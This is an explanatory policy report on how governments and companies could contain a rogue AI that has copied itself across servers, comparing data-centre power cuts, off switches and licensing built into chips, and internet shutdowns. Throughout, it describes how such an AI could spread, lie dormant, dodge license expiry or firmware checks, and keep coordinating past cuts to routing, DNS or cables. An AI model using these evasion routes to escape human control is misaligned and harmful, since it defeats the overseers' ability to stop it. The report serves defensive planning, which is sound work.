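Such models typically use only a small part of their weights, say 50 billion, to process each token (a word or piece of a word). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token, so training on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip managed 10¹⁵ operations a second, the eight-chip server that can run the model would need about 24 years to train it. The figures vary between models, but no plausible change to them would make that server enough for training.

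With cooling, the server might draw 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as fifteen American homes. Regulators are only starting to track far larger sites. Draft rules that Wharton describes would require the owners and operators of a computing site to register with NERC only if it draws at least 50 megawatts, enough for about 2,500 such servers. A rogue AI with a thousand copies would need 20 megawatts, and it could spread the copies over many buildings. High power use can help investigators find a training site, but it would not reveal one extra server in a building that already holds thousands.

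There is no public count of the sites that could host a copy. PBS News' *Study reveals energy demands and emissions of America's data centers* (2026) covers a Harvard study of the 400 largest data centers in the United States. Each of these probably has enough power to run many copies, although some may lack suitable chips. Universities, companies and smaller cloud firms also own eight-chip servers, so the American total is more likely in the thousands, and there are many more sites abroad.

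Barnett and colleagues list tracking down the AI as the first emergency measure. Investigators might follow its internet address to a machine, or use tools that recognize AI-written text. They hope to find it in a few data centers, but in the pessimistic case the copies run on personal computers or on a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and finding them all could be "effectively impossible". Even in an easier case, an address may lead only to somebody else's cloud account, as it could have in the July break-in.

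Preparation could make the search easier. Barnett and colleagues say that tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centers are technically ready now, but that chips able to report their own location still need a great deal of work. They want international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon because it will only get harder. They also list measures to slow an AI's spread during the search. Cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms could check customers' identities more strictly. Security teams could look for software flaws before an AI exploits them, and governments could ask the public not to help it. Strict identity checks would probably help most, since they would also leave a record of who rented which machines, but they do nothing about machines that an AI has hijacked.

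### Severity classes and circuit breakers

Gruetzemacher sorts the measures by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 covers anything up to the shutdown of a single facility. Class 1 includes shutting down groups of machines or whole cloud regions, disrupting networks and disabling robots. In Class 2, governments shut down critical infrastructure, such as power, across wide areas and accept catastrophic harm to prevent something worse.

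By this measure, every step in the Brown ladder, including the grid cut, could belong to Class 0 as long as it affects one building. Colgan and colleagues think a power shutdown is most useful in a middle range of cases, where a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that defenders can identify. They think officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside in a civilizational emergency. Gruetzemacher thinks an AI found outside one data center is probably already in many, and so expects the next response after a single shutdown to be far broader. Which view is right probably depends on whether the AI tries to spread. As far as anyone knows, the agents at OpenAI did not try to move their weights.

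Gruetzemacher also distinguishes two ways of applying the measures. One is the circuit breaker, which trips automatically when some limit is passed and which people can reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading this way after a sharp fall, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdown systems. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents among ordinary AI systems, where cutting the link between them may be enough. OpenAI's planned system for ending a test when nobody on call responds is a Class 0 circuit breaker.

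Gruetzemacher prefers escalation for stopping an AI that works against its operators. People authorize each measure, with higher-ranking officials deciding on the more severe ones, and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. A quick reset would be dangerous because the AI could wait for it. Governments could build circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, whereas escalation requires national-security authority that is harder to arrange.

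The 2026 event in Virginia shows how automatic protection can go wrong. Each data center's controls protected its own equipment, but together they withdrew thousands of megawatts, and the first withdrawal helped trigger the second. A false alarm could likewise stop many services at once if AI circuit breakers all respond to the same signal. Gruetzemacher mostly rules them out for Class 2 for this reason. The exception is when the AI has already crippled people's ability to respond, and a breaker with an extreme threshold might be the only defense left. Gruetzemacher also wants breakers to fail safe, so that tampering with one leaves the AI disconnected.

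Barnett and colleagues use "circuit breakers" differently, to mean mechanisms in stock markets, power grids and supply chains that would limit the damage from an AI without stopping it.

### Harm to hospitals, banks and the grid

Shutting down a whole data center would mostly affect people who have nothing to do with the AI. If the AI runs on one server in a 50-megawatt data center, cutting the site's power would stop about 2,500 servers' worth of computing to reach that one. In a colocation building, the other servers might hold a hospital's patient records or run a bank's payment system. An operator who knows the building can switch off one customer's machines and leave the rest running. Officials working without the operator may have to either shut down the whole building or leave it all running.

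Hospitals and banks often keep a second copy of important systems at another site, so the loss of one building might cause only a short disruption. That protection weakens when defenders close many sites in the same region. The risk is concentrated in places such as Northern Virginia, where Dominion reports that two clusters of data centers have reached maximum demands of about 4,250 and 2,190 megawatts. Dominion also states that these clusters handle 70 percent of the world's internet traffic. That figure is hard to verify, but a regional shutdown would be felt abroad even if the true share were much smaller.

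Cutting power to a whole district would be even worse, because homes and small clinics without generators would lose power immediately while the data center kept running on backup power.

A sudden mass shutdown could also endanger the grid. Power plants must match demand at every moment, and when a lot of demand vanishes, frequency and voltage rise, which can force plants offline and cause blackouts. Blunt and Hiller report that Texas's grid operator considers its system at risk if about 2,600 megawatts drop off at once. The larger Mid-Atlantic grid was carrying about 100,000 megawatts in July 2026 when it lost about 3,800 megawatts of demand, and it was back within its limits in nine minutes. Defenders who wanted to close a whole cluster might therefore have to do it in stages, which would give an AI more time to move. They would also have to reconnect the sites gradually, since NERC warns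 that uncontrolled reconnection of large loads can cause problems too.

Leaving the AI running also harms people. In Brown's hypothetical case, the agent has broken into organizations including hospital systems. Feldgoise and colleagues accept that a broad, disruptive cut may be justified when an agent has escaped without its operator knowing.

Gruetzemacher proposes preparing in advance to make shutdowns less harmful, starting with food supplies, medicines and spare capacity in the power system. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to order a shutdown when they need one if they expect the harm to be manageable. That seems plausible, but the same expectation could also lead them to order one too readily.

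## Design studies: off switches built into AI chips

Data centers have backup power, so the final decision to shut one down usually rests with its operator. An off switch built into the chips would move that decision to someone outside the building. Engineers have published detailed designs, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026), a review of twenty hardware governance mechanisms, classed off switches as plausible but without a working prototype. The evidence is therefore about whether the designs should work, since nobody has yet had a finished chip to attack.

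### A command to stop and a permission to run

The simplest design is a stop command. The chip maker gives each chip an identity number and stores a public key on it. Whoever holds the matching private key can sign messages, and the chip can use the public key to check a signature but not to forge one. To stop a chip, the authority signs a message containing its identity number and sends it over the network. The chip checks the signature and halts if it is genuine. This could take seconds and could stop one server among thousands.

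An "off" signal works only if it reaches the chip. An operator can block it by unplugging the network cable, and an AI that controls the server around the chip may be able to filter it out. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that there is no reliable way to send such a signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown places.

Offline licensing reverses the default, so that a chip runs only while it has permission, and the permission runs out. Petrie's design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, on each chip. Each block works like this:

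1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero, and the part of the chip it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a long random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authorizer.
3. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block shuts off its part of the chip until a new license arrives.

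The random number prevents an owner from using a license twice. A chip cut off from the network receives no new license and stops when its allowance ends, so isolating it doesn't defeat this design. Owners with good reasons to keep machines offline could carry requests and licenses on a storage device.

Chips that need a license to run don't stop until their current license runs out. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives an example license of 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. If the authorizer stops renewing licenses on Monday, the last chips may run until the following Monday, while a terabyte of weights can reach another site in minutes. Shorter licenses would cut the wait, but a fault at the authorizer would then stop lawful users sooner. Licensing can't prevent a rogue AI's first copies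 from spreading, though it can limit how long they run.

Defenders would also need to know whose license to withhold, because a rogue copy on a rented server would run under the owner's license like any other program. In situation (c), where nobody has a full list of the machines, the authorizer would have to withhold licenses from every chip. That would stop most AI services, including any that defenders were using, but it would do much less harm than a wide power cut because hospitals and ordinary computers would keep working. It might also help with Gruetzemacher's problem of dormant copies, because governments could restore power and networks while leaving the AI chips off, and a copy hidden on a disk could not restart on them.

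### Four proposals and how far they have got

| Proposal | State in late 2026 | Tampering it is meant to resist | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware-based licensing | Paper, though some chips on sale have the security features it needs | Altered or outdated firmware, reused licenses; weak against physical attack | About six months of development, plus reporting by owners |
| Embedded off switches | Paper | Physical attacks on thousands of chips | Under 1 percent of the chip's area, but only in new chips |
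| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Papers | Physical attack, eventually by states | Unknown loss of speed; several years of development |
| Location verification | Shipped software | Chips pretending to be nearer than they are | Under $1 million for a network of servers over several years |

In Petrie's 2024 design, a license is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number and the amount of running time it allows. The chip's firmware, the low-level software it loads when it starts, rejects any license whose serial number is not higher than the last one used. Petrie concluded from public documents that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, probably had the necessary features, and estimated that a robust version of the design would take six months to develop. A firmware update could then add it to chips already sold, which is impossible for designs that change the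 hardware.

This design may also be the most exposed to a rogue AI. Physical attacks need laboratory equipment and someone to use it, but an AI could look for a software flaw from anywhere. A flaw in one release would remain usable on every chip that had not updated to a later one. Owners might also save up unused licenses, so Petrie suggests making them prove they have used their old ones before they get more.

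Embedded switches are harder to defeat because an attacker must disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block, some using no cryptography at all, so that one mathematical breakthrough would not unlock the whole chip.

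However, Petrie aims to stop someone from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, and treats a secret billion-dollar project as the main threat. That goal fits the task of preventing secret training. But running a copy of a large model takes only four to ten chips, and a well-equipped human accomplice might manage to unlock that many one at a time.

The same mismatch affects a RAND proposal that Ansari describes, in which a chip with an expired license falls back to 1 percent of its performance. Training a leading model at that speed would be hopeless, but running one might not be. If a model uses 50 billion weights for each token, as in the earlier estimate, at about two operations per weight, each token takes 10¹¹ operations. Eight chips that normally perform 10¹⁵ operations a second each would still perform 8 × 10¹³ together, enough for at most 800 tokens a second. Real output would be much lower,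 perhaps only a few tokens a second if the limit also slowed the chips' memory, but the copy would still be running. An emergency switch therefore has to stop the chip completely.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most ambitious proposal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. The second processor could also block the chip unless an update was installed about every three months, and the people in charge could shorten that interval in a crisis.

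Unlike a plain off switch, FlexHEGs could also encrypt a model's weights before they leave the device, so that only approved devices could decrypt them. If an AI copied its own weights to an unapproved server, the file would be useless there. This would address the spread itself, but only for models that had never been outside such devices, so it would not help with open-weight models.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. According to Ansari, nobody has published a measurement of how much the second processor would slow the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the device would need a reliable clock to enforce a time limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that tightening security on an AI chip may delay the whole product, and quotes a hardware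 expert who found it "very difficult" to persuade companies to give up performance for security.

The fourth proposal, location verification, would help defenders find a machine, which they must do before they can single it out, but it would not switch the machine off. Trusted servers send the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so a chip whose reply comes back within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometers from the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged a software version feasible and fairly cheap.

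In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise about a CSET study that compared ways of locating chips. Only physical inspection and timed signals passed the study's four tests (verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable), and timed signals never did worse per dollar in more than ten million simulated scenarios. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy of timed signals at about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough to identify a country but not a building.

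This is the only one of the four with a product in use. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in AI) outside the United States to use its free tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covers 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News, and Nvidia gave no start date.

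### How many chips would have a switch

Even a perfect switch would at first be only in new chips. Suppose that every chip made from today on has a switch, no old chip retires, and the world's total AI compute grows *k*-fold each year. After *n* years, the total is *kⁿ* times today's, so the share without a switch is 1/*kⁿ*. If compute doubles every year, that share is 12.5 percent after three years.

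Growth has been faster than that. Barnett and colleagues cite 2025 forecasts of a tenfold increase in two years and a hundredfold increase by 2030. At the first rate, *k* is √10, or about 3.2, and 3 percent of compute would still have no switch after three years. At the second, *k* is about 2.5, and 6 percent would have none.

The assumption that every new chip has a switch from today is far too optimistic. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need eighteen months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take four more years to become widespread. If *d* years pass before new chips have the switch, the stock without one grows to *C* × *kᵈ*. At 3.2-fold annual growth, a delay of eighteen months leaves nearly six times today's compute without a switch, and a delay of four years leaves about a hundred times. A firmware update for existing chips would help a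 great deal. If owners of 90 percent of the old compute installed it, the 3 percent would shrink to 0.3 percent. But smugglers and others with something to hide would be the least likely to install it.

The formula measures the share of the world's computing that is outside the switch's reach, but even a small share could include enough chips for a rogue AI to keep running. According to Tavenner, one estimate is that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At ten chips per copy, those alone could run 45,000 copies of a trillion-weight model. Older chips are slower but still work, and an AI would have a strong reason to move to them if licenses stopped elsewhere. Smaller models can also run on gaming hardware, which these proposals mostly don't cover.

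Still, a few states could start the change. By Ansari's count, fewer than two dozen plants could make advanced chips (below 14 nanometers) in 2023, and the dominant manufacturers were TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad. If the United States, Taiwan and South Korea required a switch, most new advanced chips worldwide would have one, including those in countries that had not agreed to the requirement. Few other emergency measures could reach so far beyond the states that adopt them. However, Ansari thinks this opportunity is shrinking, and a switch under foreign control would give other states another reason to build their own chip industries.

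### Who would hold the keys

Petrie advises against giving chip makers the license keys, although this would be quickest because they already hold the keys that sign their firmware. His concern is their conflicts of interest, such as a fear of bad publicity if they deny licenses. Chip makers could still deliver licenses that a regulator had approved.

A single government could also hold the keys. It could act fast, but every other country's AI industry would then depend on its goodwill. Alternatively, each government could hold the keys for chips on its own territory, since the maker can give different batches different keys. That would be easier for governments to accept, but copies of the AI would keep running in any country that refused to act.

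The remaining option is to split control between states, so that a license is valid only if enough of them sign it. Petrie suggests two-thirds as an example, and Petrie and colleagues would let the rules for flexHEGs depend on a quorum of states. Splitting control also protects against theft, since one stolen key would not be enough to make a license.

With licensing, states sign to let the chips run, which makes it hard to choose how many signatures to require. If *m* of *n* states must sign, any *n* − *m* + 1 states can stop every chip by withholding their signatures. With nine states and a two-thirds rule, chips need six signatures, so any four states can shut them all down. If all nine must sign, any one state can switch off the world's AI chips. If one signature is enough, all nine must agree before anything stops, and one dissenter can keep a rogue AI supplied with licenses. Lowering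 the number of states needed to stop an AI in an emergency also lowers the number needed to use the switch for coercion.

Ansari found no prototype of shared control of this kind, even for approving the start of training runs, and calls it speculative. Unsettled questions include who chooses the signatories and what happens when one does not answer.

### Objections to a built-in switch

In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The company argued that hackers would use them to get into the chips. This worry is strongest for a stop command, because anyone who could forge one could shut down a competitor. In the embedded design, the chip stores only a public key, so it holds no secret to steal, and outsiders can inspect the published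 design. Petrie and colleagues would also prevent anyone from triggering a flexHEG's self-disabling response remotely.

These replies mostly shift the risk rather than remove it. Anyone who destroyed every copy of the license keys would permanently disable the chips, so Petrie wants backups in several places. Security hardware also has a poor record. Ansari cites SGX, the protected area inside Intel's processors, where researchers repeatedly found weaknesses.

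Foreign buyers worry instead that the switch's owner could use it against them. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Beijing has also not approved large-scale imports of the newer H200, and about 600,000 of them were waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited in *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026). Beijing's reasons may have more to do with supporting Chinese chip makers than with backdoors.

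*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. This could show buyers that the chips contain no hidden switch, but it would not show how a government will use a disclosed one. Ansari says the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many states would reject a single point of geopolitical leverage. Shared keys are the best available response, but states would first have to agree on who signs.

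### The bills in Congress

American lawmakers have concentrated on smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department one year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, quotes the text in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and notes that the mechanism can be software, hardware or just a "periodic" audit, which owners might anticipate. The mechanism is meant to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The bill doesn't require the chip to stop working, and it covers only chips abroad, so it wouldn't help stop an AI running on chips in Virginia.

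The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The bill is now close to passing. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least eighteen months. The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chip-making machines and give partner countries 150 days to align their own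 rules (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). None of the three had become law by December 5. Separate kill-switch bills target AI developers.

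## Network studies: what it would take to cut the internet

Chips with off switches are years away, but governments and companies could try to cut networks today. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines whether that would work. Vermeer, the RAND scientist who called a global cutoff almost impossible, assumes a severe form of situation (c), in which an AI has spread across the world, or soon will, and threatens imminent catastrophe. The paper considers only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice: a global internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulse, and using other AI against the rogue one. A shutdown would be meant to keep the AI from copying itself to new machines and to stop existing copies from coordinating.

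### How networks find one another

The internet consists of separate networks, each run by one organization, such as a phone company, a university or a cloud firm. *BGP in 2025* (2026), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, counts about 77,900 of them. About 11,400 carry traffic for other networks, and the remaining 66,500 carry only their own. Vermeer puts the total at about 200,000, perhaps by including registered networks that do not appear in public routing.

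These networks find routes to one another with the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP. Each network sends its neighbors a list of the blocks of addresses it can reach. A neighbor compares each route with those it already has, chooses the best one and passes it on, naming itself as the next stop. When a route disappears, a network looks for a replacement among the routes its other neighbors have offered, and it tells its neighbors about the loss only if it finds none.

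If a hospital buys its connection from two providers and one withdraws its route, other networks automatically switch to the route through the second. Both providers have to act to make the hospital unreachable. Each network builds its own view of the routes from what its neighbors send it, so there is no master table that one authority could edit.

Vermeer therefore looks at the backbone companies, known as Tier 1 providers, which can reach the entire internet without paying anyone else to carry their traffic. If all of them withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would probably become unreachable. But nobody publishes a definitive list of these companies, and Vermeer thinks most are outside the United States. Monitoring systems would notice the disturbance and might reverse it automatically. If Washington compelled only the American providers, it might do no more than cut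 the United States off from the rest of the world. Vermeer also considers a more secure version of BGP, which could concentrate control because its certificates depend on five regional registries, but few networks have adopted it.

Even if every backbone provider took part, some traffic would probably continue. Two networks with a direct link exchange their routes without a backbone provider, and the largest companies have many such links. Vermeer also doubts that losing the backbone would stop a highly capable AI, which might set up new routes through smaller networks and machines it already controlled. Most people and businesses could not do this, so their services would stop working.

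### How names become addresses

The Domain Name System, or DNS, translates the names people use, such as example.com, into the numerical addresses computers use to reach one another. It works as a hierarchy. To find a .uk site for the first time, a computer may query a root server for the location of the .uk directory, then query that directory about the site.

The 13 root servers have 12 operators, since the American company Verisign runs two. Nine operators are American, including NASA, the US Army and the Department of Defense, according to IANA's official list, *Root Name Servers*. The others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Because all the operators are in four states that are friendly to one another, Vermeer considers DNS perhaps the more tractable target.

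But each of the 13 is a group of machines in many places that share an address, and a computer's request goes to whichever is nearest by network route. On August 11, 2026, the operators had 2,003 machines running worldwide, according to Make Tech Easier. To shut down one group, its operator would have to stop every machine in it, including those in other countries. The operators have also committed to serving everyone, and their *FAQ* says that requests to block particular countries or networks "may be politely declined or ignored". A government would therefore probably need a legal order rather than an informal request.

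Names would not stop working at once either, because computers store the answers they receive, and fewer than 1 percent of lookups need a new answer from the root. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day, while the operators say root records last at most two days in storage. The two figures roughly agree, because if the stored records had random ages when the root servers stopped, about half would expire on the first day and the rest on the second. Administrators who keep their own copy of the root file could carry on for longer.

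An AI could do the same with much less trouble. Vermeer describes DNS as "a solution to a human problem", because a program can use numeric addresses directly. A list of a million addresses in the older and still common four-byte format takes up four megabytes, compared with a terabyte for a large model's weights. Copies that saved one another's addresses before the shutdown could stay in touch, while most people would lose email, banking and any other service they reach by name.

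The argument is strongest for a capable AI that has prepared. A less capable agent might depend on ordinary software that looks up a cloud service by name every time it runs, and a DNS shutdown would stop that agent along with everyone else's programs. A shutdown might therefore work better than Vermeer expects in Gruetzemacher's scenario, where many such agents are spread over household devices and cloud servers. But defenders would have to know they were facing this weaker kind of AI before they accepted the disruption.

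### Exchanges, cables and private links

Disrupting BGP or DNS leaves the cables and switches in place, so Vermeer also looks at disconnecting them. Many networks pass traffic to one another directly at internet exchange points. Vermeer cites an Internet Society count of more than 1,500 exchange points. The Internet Society has since revised its method, which it says made the total lower but more accurate (Internet Society 2025). Finch (2025), in *Internet Society Pulse*, reports that three directories listed 1,102, 1,205 and 1,256 exchange points in September 2025.

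Submarine cables carry more than 99 percent of intercontinental data, according to the research firm TeleGeography. Burdette (2026), who works there, counts 607 cable systems in service in September 2026 in *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?*, with another 102 planned. Fourteen of those in service cross the Atlantic. TeleGeography counted 96 cables landing in the United States, and its world map shows 1,893 landing stations worldwide (TeleGeography, 2026).

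Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges, together with key groups of submarine cables, would disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. The large exchanges include those in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia. They are large partly because networks want to connect where other networks already are. An exchange with *n* members allows *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of networks to trade traffic, so 100 members make 4,950 possible pairs and 1,700 members make over 1.4 million. The São Paulo exchange has more than 1,700 members, and its traffic peaks above 40 terabits a second (Luciani and Souter, 2026, *Peering market at a glance*).

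The big European exchanges also serve networks from countries that have no suitable exchange of their own, so closing Frankfurt or Amsterdam would disrupt traffic between countries that had no part in the decision. An exchange's equipment is often in a few buildings, which makes closing the exchange look manageable.

But public exchanges handle only part of the traffic. Large companies also connect their networks privately, with a cable from one company's equipment to the other's. Luciani and Souter, who both work with the Italian exchange Namex, report that private links carry far more traffic than the public exchanges, according to members of Namex and the London exchange LINX. The biggest content companies also buy their own submarine cables. TeleGeography's *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings* covers those of Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft.

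Vermeer's estimate for the 10 to 20 largest exchanges may therefore be too high if defenders closed only the public exchange equipment. It is more plausible if they disabled whole buildings, because many private links also pass through those buildings.

Vermeer treats private links as an obstacle because they would keep working if every public exchange were shut. But these links also concentrate control. TeleGeography calculates that a handful of content companies use 74 percent of the world's international capacity. If the US government persuaded the largest American ones to halt their traffic, it could shut down much of the world's long-distance network without closing any exchanges. The same companies operate many of the data centers where a rogue copy might be running. This approach would not reach copies on other people's machines, but it would need far fewer people than closing exchanges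 one by one.

Vermeer considers a complete physical disconnection impossible in any useful time, because it would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous agreement between states. Using explosives or cutting power at the exchanges would take fewer people, but Vermeer thinks there are too many sites for one state to destroy. Every cut would send traffic to the remaining routes. In *SPARC*, Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) found that when power failures take exchanges down, traffic moves mostly to nearby sites. If four metropolitan areas failed together, up to 40 percent of the addresses they monitored in one area would switch to another of the four, which would also be down. Closing neighboring hubs together would therefore block more traffic than closing the same number far apart, but traffic with a path outside the region would still get through.

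A partial cut would slow an AI's copying more than it would hinder coordination between copies. Suppose congestion left an AI with 10 megabits a second between two sites. A terabyte of weights would take more than nine days to send, compared with thirteen minutes on a link a thousand times faster. A smaller model of 10 gigabytes would take just over two hours. A 10-kilobyte message telling another copy what to do would take less than a hundredth of a second. Defenders might gain time to contain a large model, but copies already in place could go on working together almost as before.

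### Satellites

Satellite internet also limits any cut because it doesn't depend on the cables and exchanges near its users. In the simplest arrangement, a user's dish sends data to a satellite, which relays it to a ground station in the same region. The ground station connects to the internet through ordinary cables, so the government of the country it stands in can close it.

Links between satellites remove that point of control. A satellite above the user can pass data by laser from one satellite to the next until it reaches one above a ground station in another country. Even if a government closed every exchange, cable landing and ground station on its territory, satellite users could still send data out of the country.

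The largest such network is SpaceX's Starlink, which makes up about two-thirds of all active satellites, according to Space Daily's *On 19 August 2026, SpaceX pushed its Starlink constellation past 11,000 satellites* (2026). Kenney's *How Many Starlink Satellites Are In Orbit Today?* (2026) found outside counts from 10,061 to 11,102 in October, and a company figure of "over 6,750" that is probably out of date. In its stock-market filing, SpaceX reported about 9,600 satellites and 10.3 million subscribers in 164 countries and territories at the end of March, according to Fortune (2026).

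SpaceX can switch off satellite service over a whole country, because its network tracks roughly where each dish is and can refuse to serve it. The country's own government can refuse the company a license, seize dishes or jam their signals, but jamming covers limited areas and searching for small dishes takes time. The US government has more direct leverage because SpaceX is an American company. It can therefore influence satellite connections in most of the world, while other governments depend on one foreign firm to cut them off.

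SpaceX also owns what Fortune describes as the world's largest AI training cluster. In some emergencies, officials could be asking SpaceX to cut satellite service while the AI was running on the company's own machines. A global cut would also require other satellite operators to act, including Chinese ones that Washington cannot command.

Satellites couldn't keep the AI's whole network going. TeleGeography estimates that moving data by satellite costs 2,800 times as much as by cable, and says that satellites cannot replace cables. At an upload speed of 20 megabits a second, a single dish would need nearly five days to send a terabyte. The greater risk, as with a partial cut on the ground, is that small messages get through and let distant copies coordinate.

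### A global cut, an isolated country or a blocked address

Defenders could try to cut the internet globally, isolate one country, or block particular addresses. How many people and states must agree depends heavily on which they choose.

| Goal | Who would have to act | States that must agree | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global cut through routing | Nearly all backbone providers | Every state where one has its headquarters | Traffic on direct links |
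| Global cut through names | 12 root operators | Four | Programs that already have numerical addresses |
| Global cut of physical links | Operators of over 1,000 exchanges and 607 cable systems, owners of private links, satellite companies | Nearly all | Anything on a link that defenders miss |
| Isolating a country that agrees | Its international carriers and the satellite companies serving it | That country, plus the satellite companies' home states | Traffic inside the country |
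| Isolating a country that refuses | Whoever runs the other end of each link, plus satellite companies | Every state with a direct link to it | Traffic inside the country, and any link left open |
| Blocking an address | The network hosting it, or that network's providers | Usually one | The AI, once it has moved to a new address |

Cutting off the internet worldwide through the root servers would need the fewest states, but a well-prepared AI could ignore that cut most easily. Cutting the physical links would hinder the AI most, but almost every state would have to take part.

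Isolating a single country is the most realistic way to cut the internet at scale, if its government agrees. To isolate itself, the United States would have to deal with its 96 cables, its land connections to Canada and Mexico, and the satellite operators. That is a large job, but one government has authority over most of it. Isolation could protect a country that the AI had not yet reached, or protect everyone else if all the copies were inside the isolated country. If copies were already on both sides, those on each side could keep working.

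Isolation would also do more damage in some countries than in others. The Internet Society's *IXP Tracker* lists 31 countries and territories that have large population centers but no reported internet exchange point, where local networks can connect to each other directly. Without one, traffic between two local networks may go abroad and come back, so cutting the border links could stop a message between two offices in the same city. An isolated country would also need root servers within its borders, or copies of their records, to keep domain names working for more than a couple of days.

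If the country refused, every state at the other end of one of its links would have to close that link. If it has links to five neighbors and only four close theirs, the fifth can still carry traffic to the rest of the world, though perhaps slowly. The more neighbors the country has, the more likely it is that one will not cooperate, and satellites give it a route that bypasses all of them.

Any network can block traffic from an address without asking anyone, but this protects only that network and its customers. The company hosting the machine at that address can take it offline for everyone. If the company refuses, its internet providers can disconnect its whole network. About 85 percent of networks carry no traffic for others, so disconnecting one of them would cut off all its own users but would not break other networks' routes.

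But officials must know an address before they can block it, and an AI that loses one machine can continue from another. Blocking addresses is therefore useful mainly in situation (b), where defenders have identified the sites. In situation (c), they would block addresses as they found them while the AI acquired new ones. The AI could also work through a large cloud service, where blocking a shared address would cut off many other customers too.

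### Containing the AI without removing it

Vermeer concludes that an internet shutdown, by any of the three methods, would at best contain the AI but not eradicate it. Copies would keep running wherever they had chips and power. A copy that controlled a factory or a power station could still do harm there without an outside connection.

People would then have to find and remove those copies without the internet. Investigators normally use the network to inspect distant machines, compare evidence with other companies and send out software fixes. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face realized that they were investigating the same attack only after OpenAI got in touch. With the internet down, even that contact would depend on whatever phone, radio or private government links still worked, and many phone services now run over the internet too.

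The public would lose much more. Vermeer lists industrial controls, finance, public safety, traffic control and military functions among the systems that depend on the internet, and TeleGeography says submarine cables carry more than $12 trillion in financial transactions a day. A shutdown would therefore have to end soon, perhaps before the search was complete. If it slowed the search a lot and the AI only a little, defenders could end up worse off than if they had left the internet running.

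If most AI chips needed regularly renewed licenses to run, a network cut would also stop new licenses from arriving. Officials could restore the internet once the last licenses had run out and still keep the AI chips off.

Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary, and nobody has tried a global shutdown. The paper also deliberately excludes measures that depend on long coordination with other states. It is strong evidence that the United States could not reliably carry out a global shutdown alone at short notice, but much weaker evidence about what states could do together if they had prepared. Vermeer similarly concludes that planning before a crisis could make local, regional and national measures available that a single government could not improvise. Gruetzemacher wants countries to prepare ways to split their networks into segments, so that officials could close off one part while hospitals,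 banks and investigators stayed connected in the rest.

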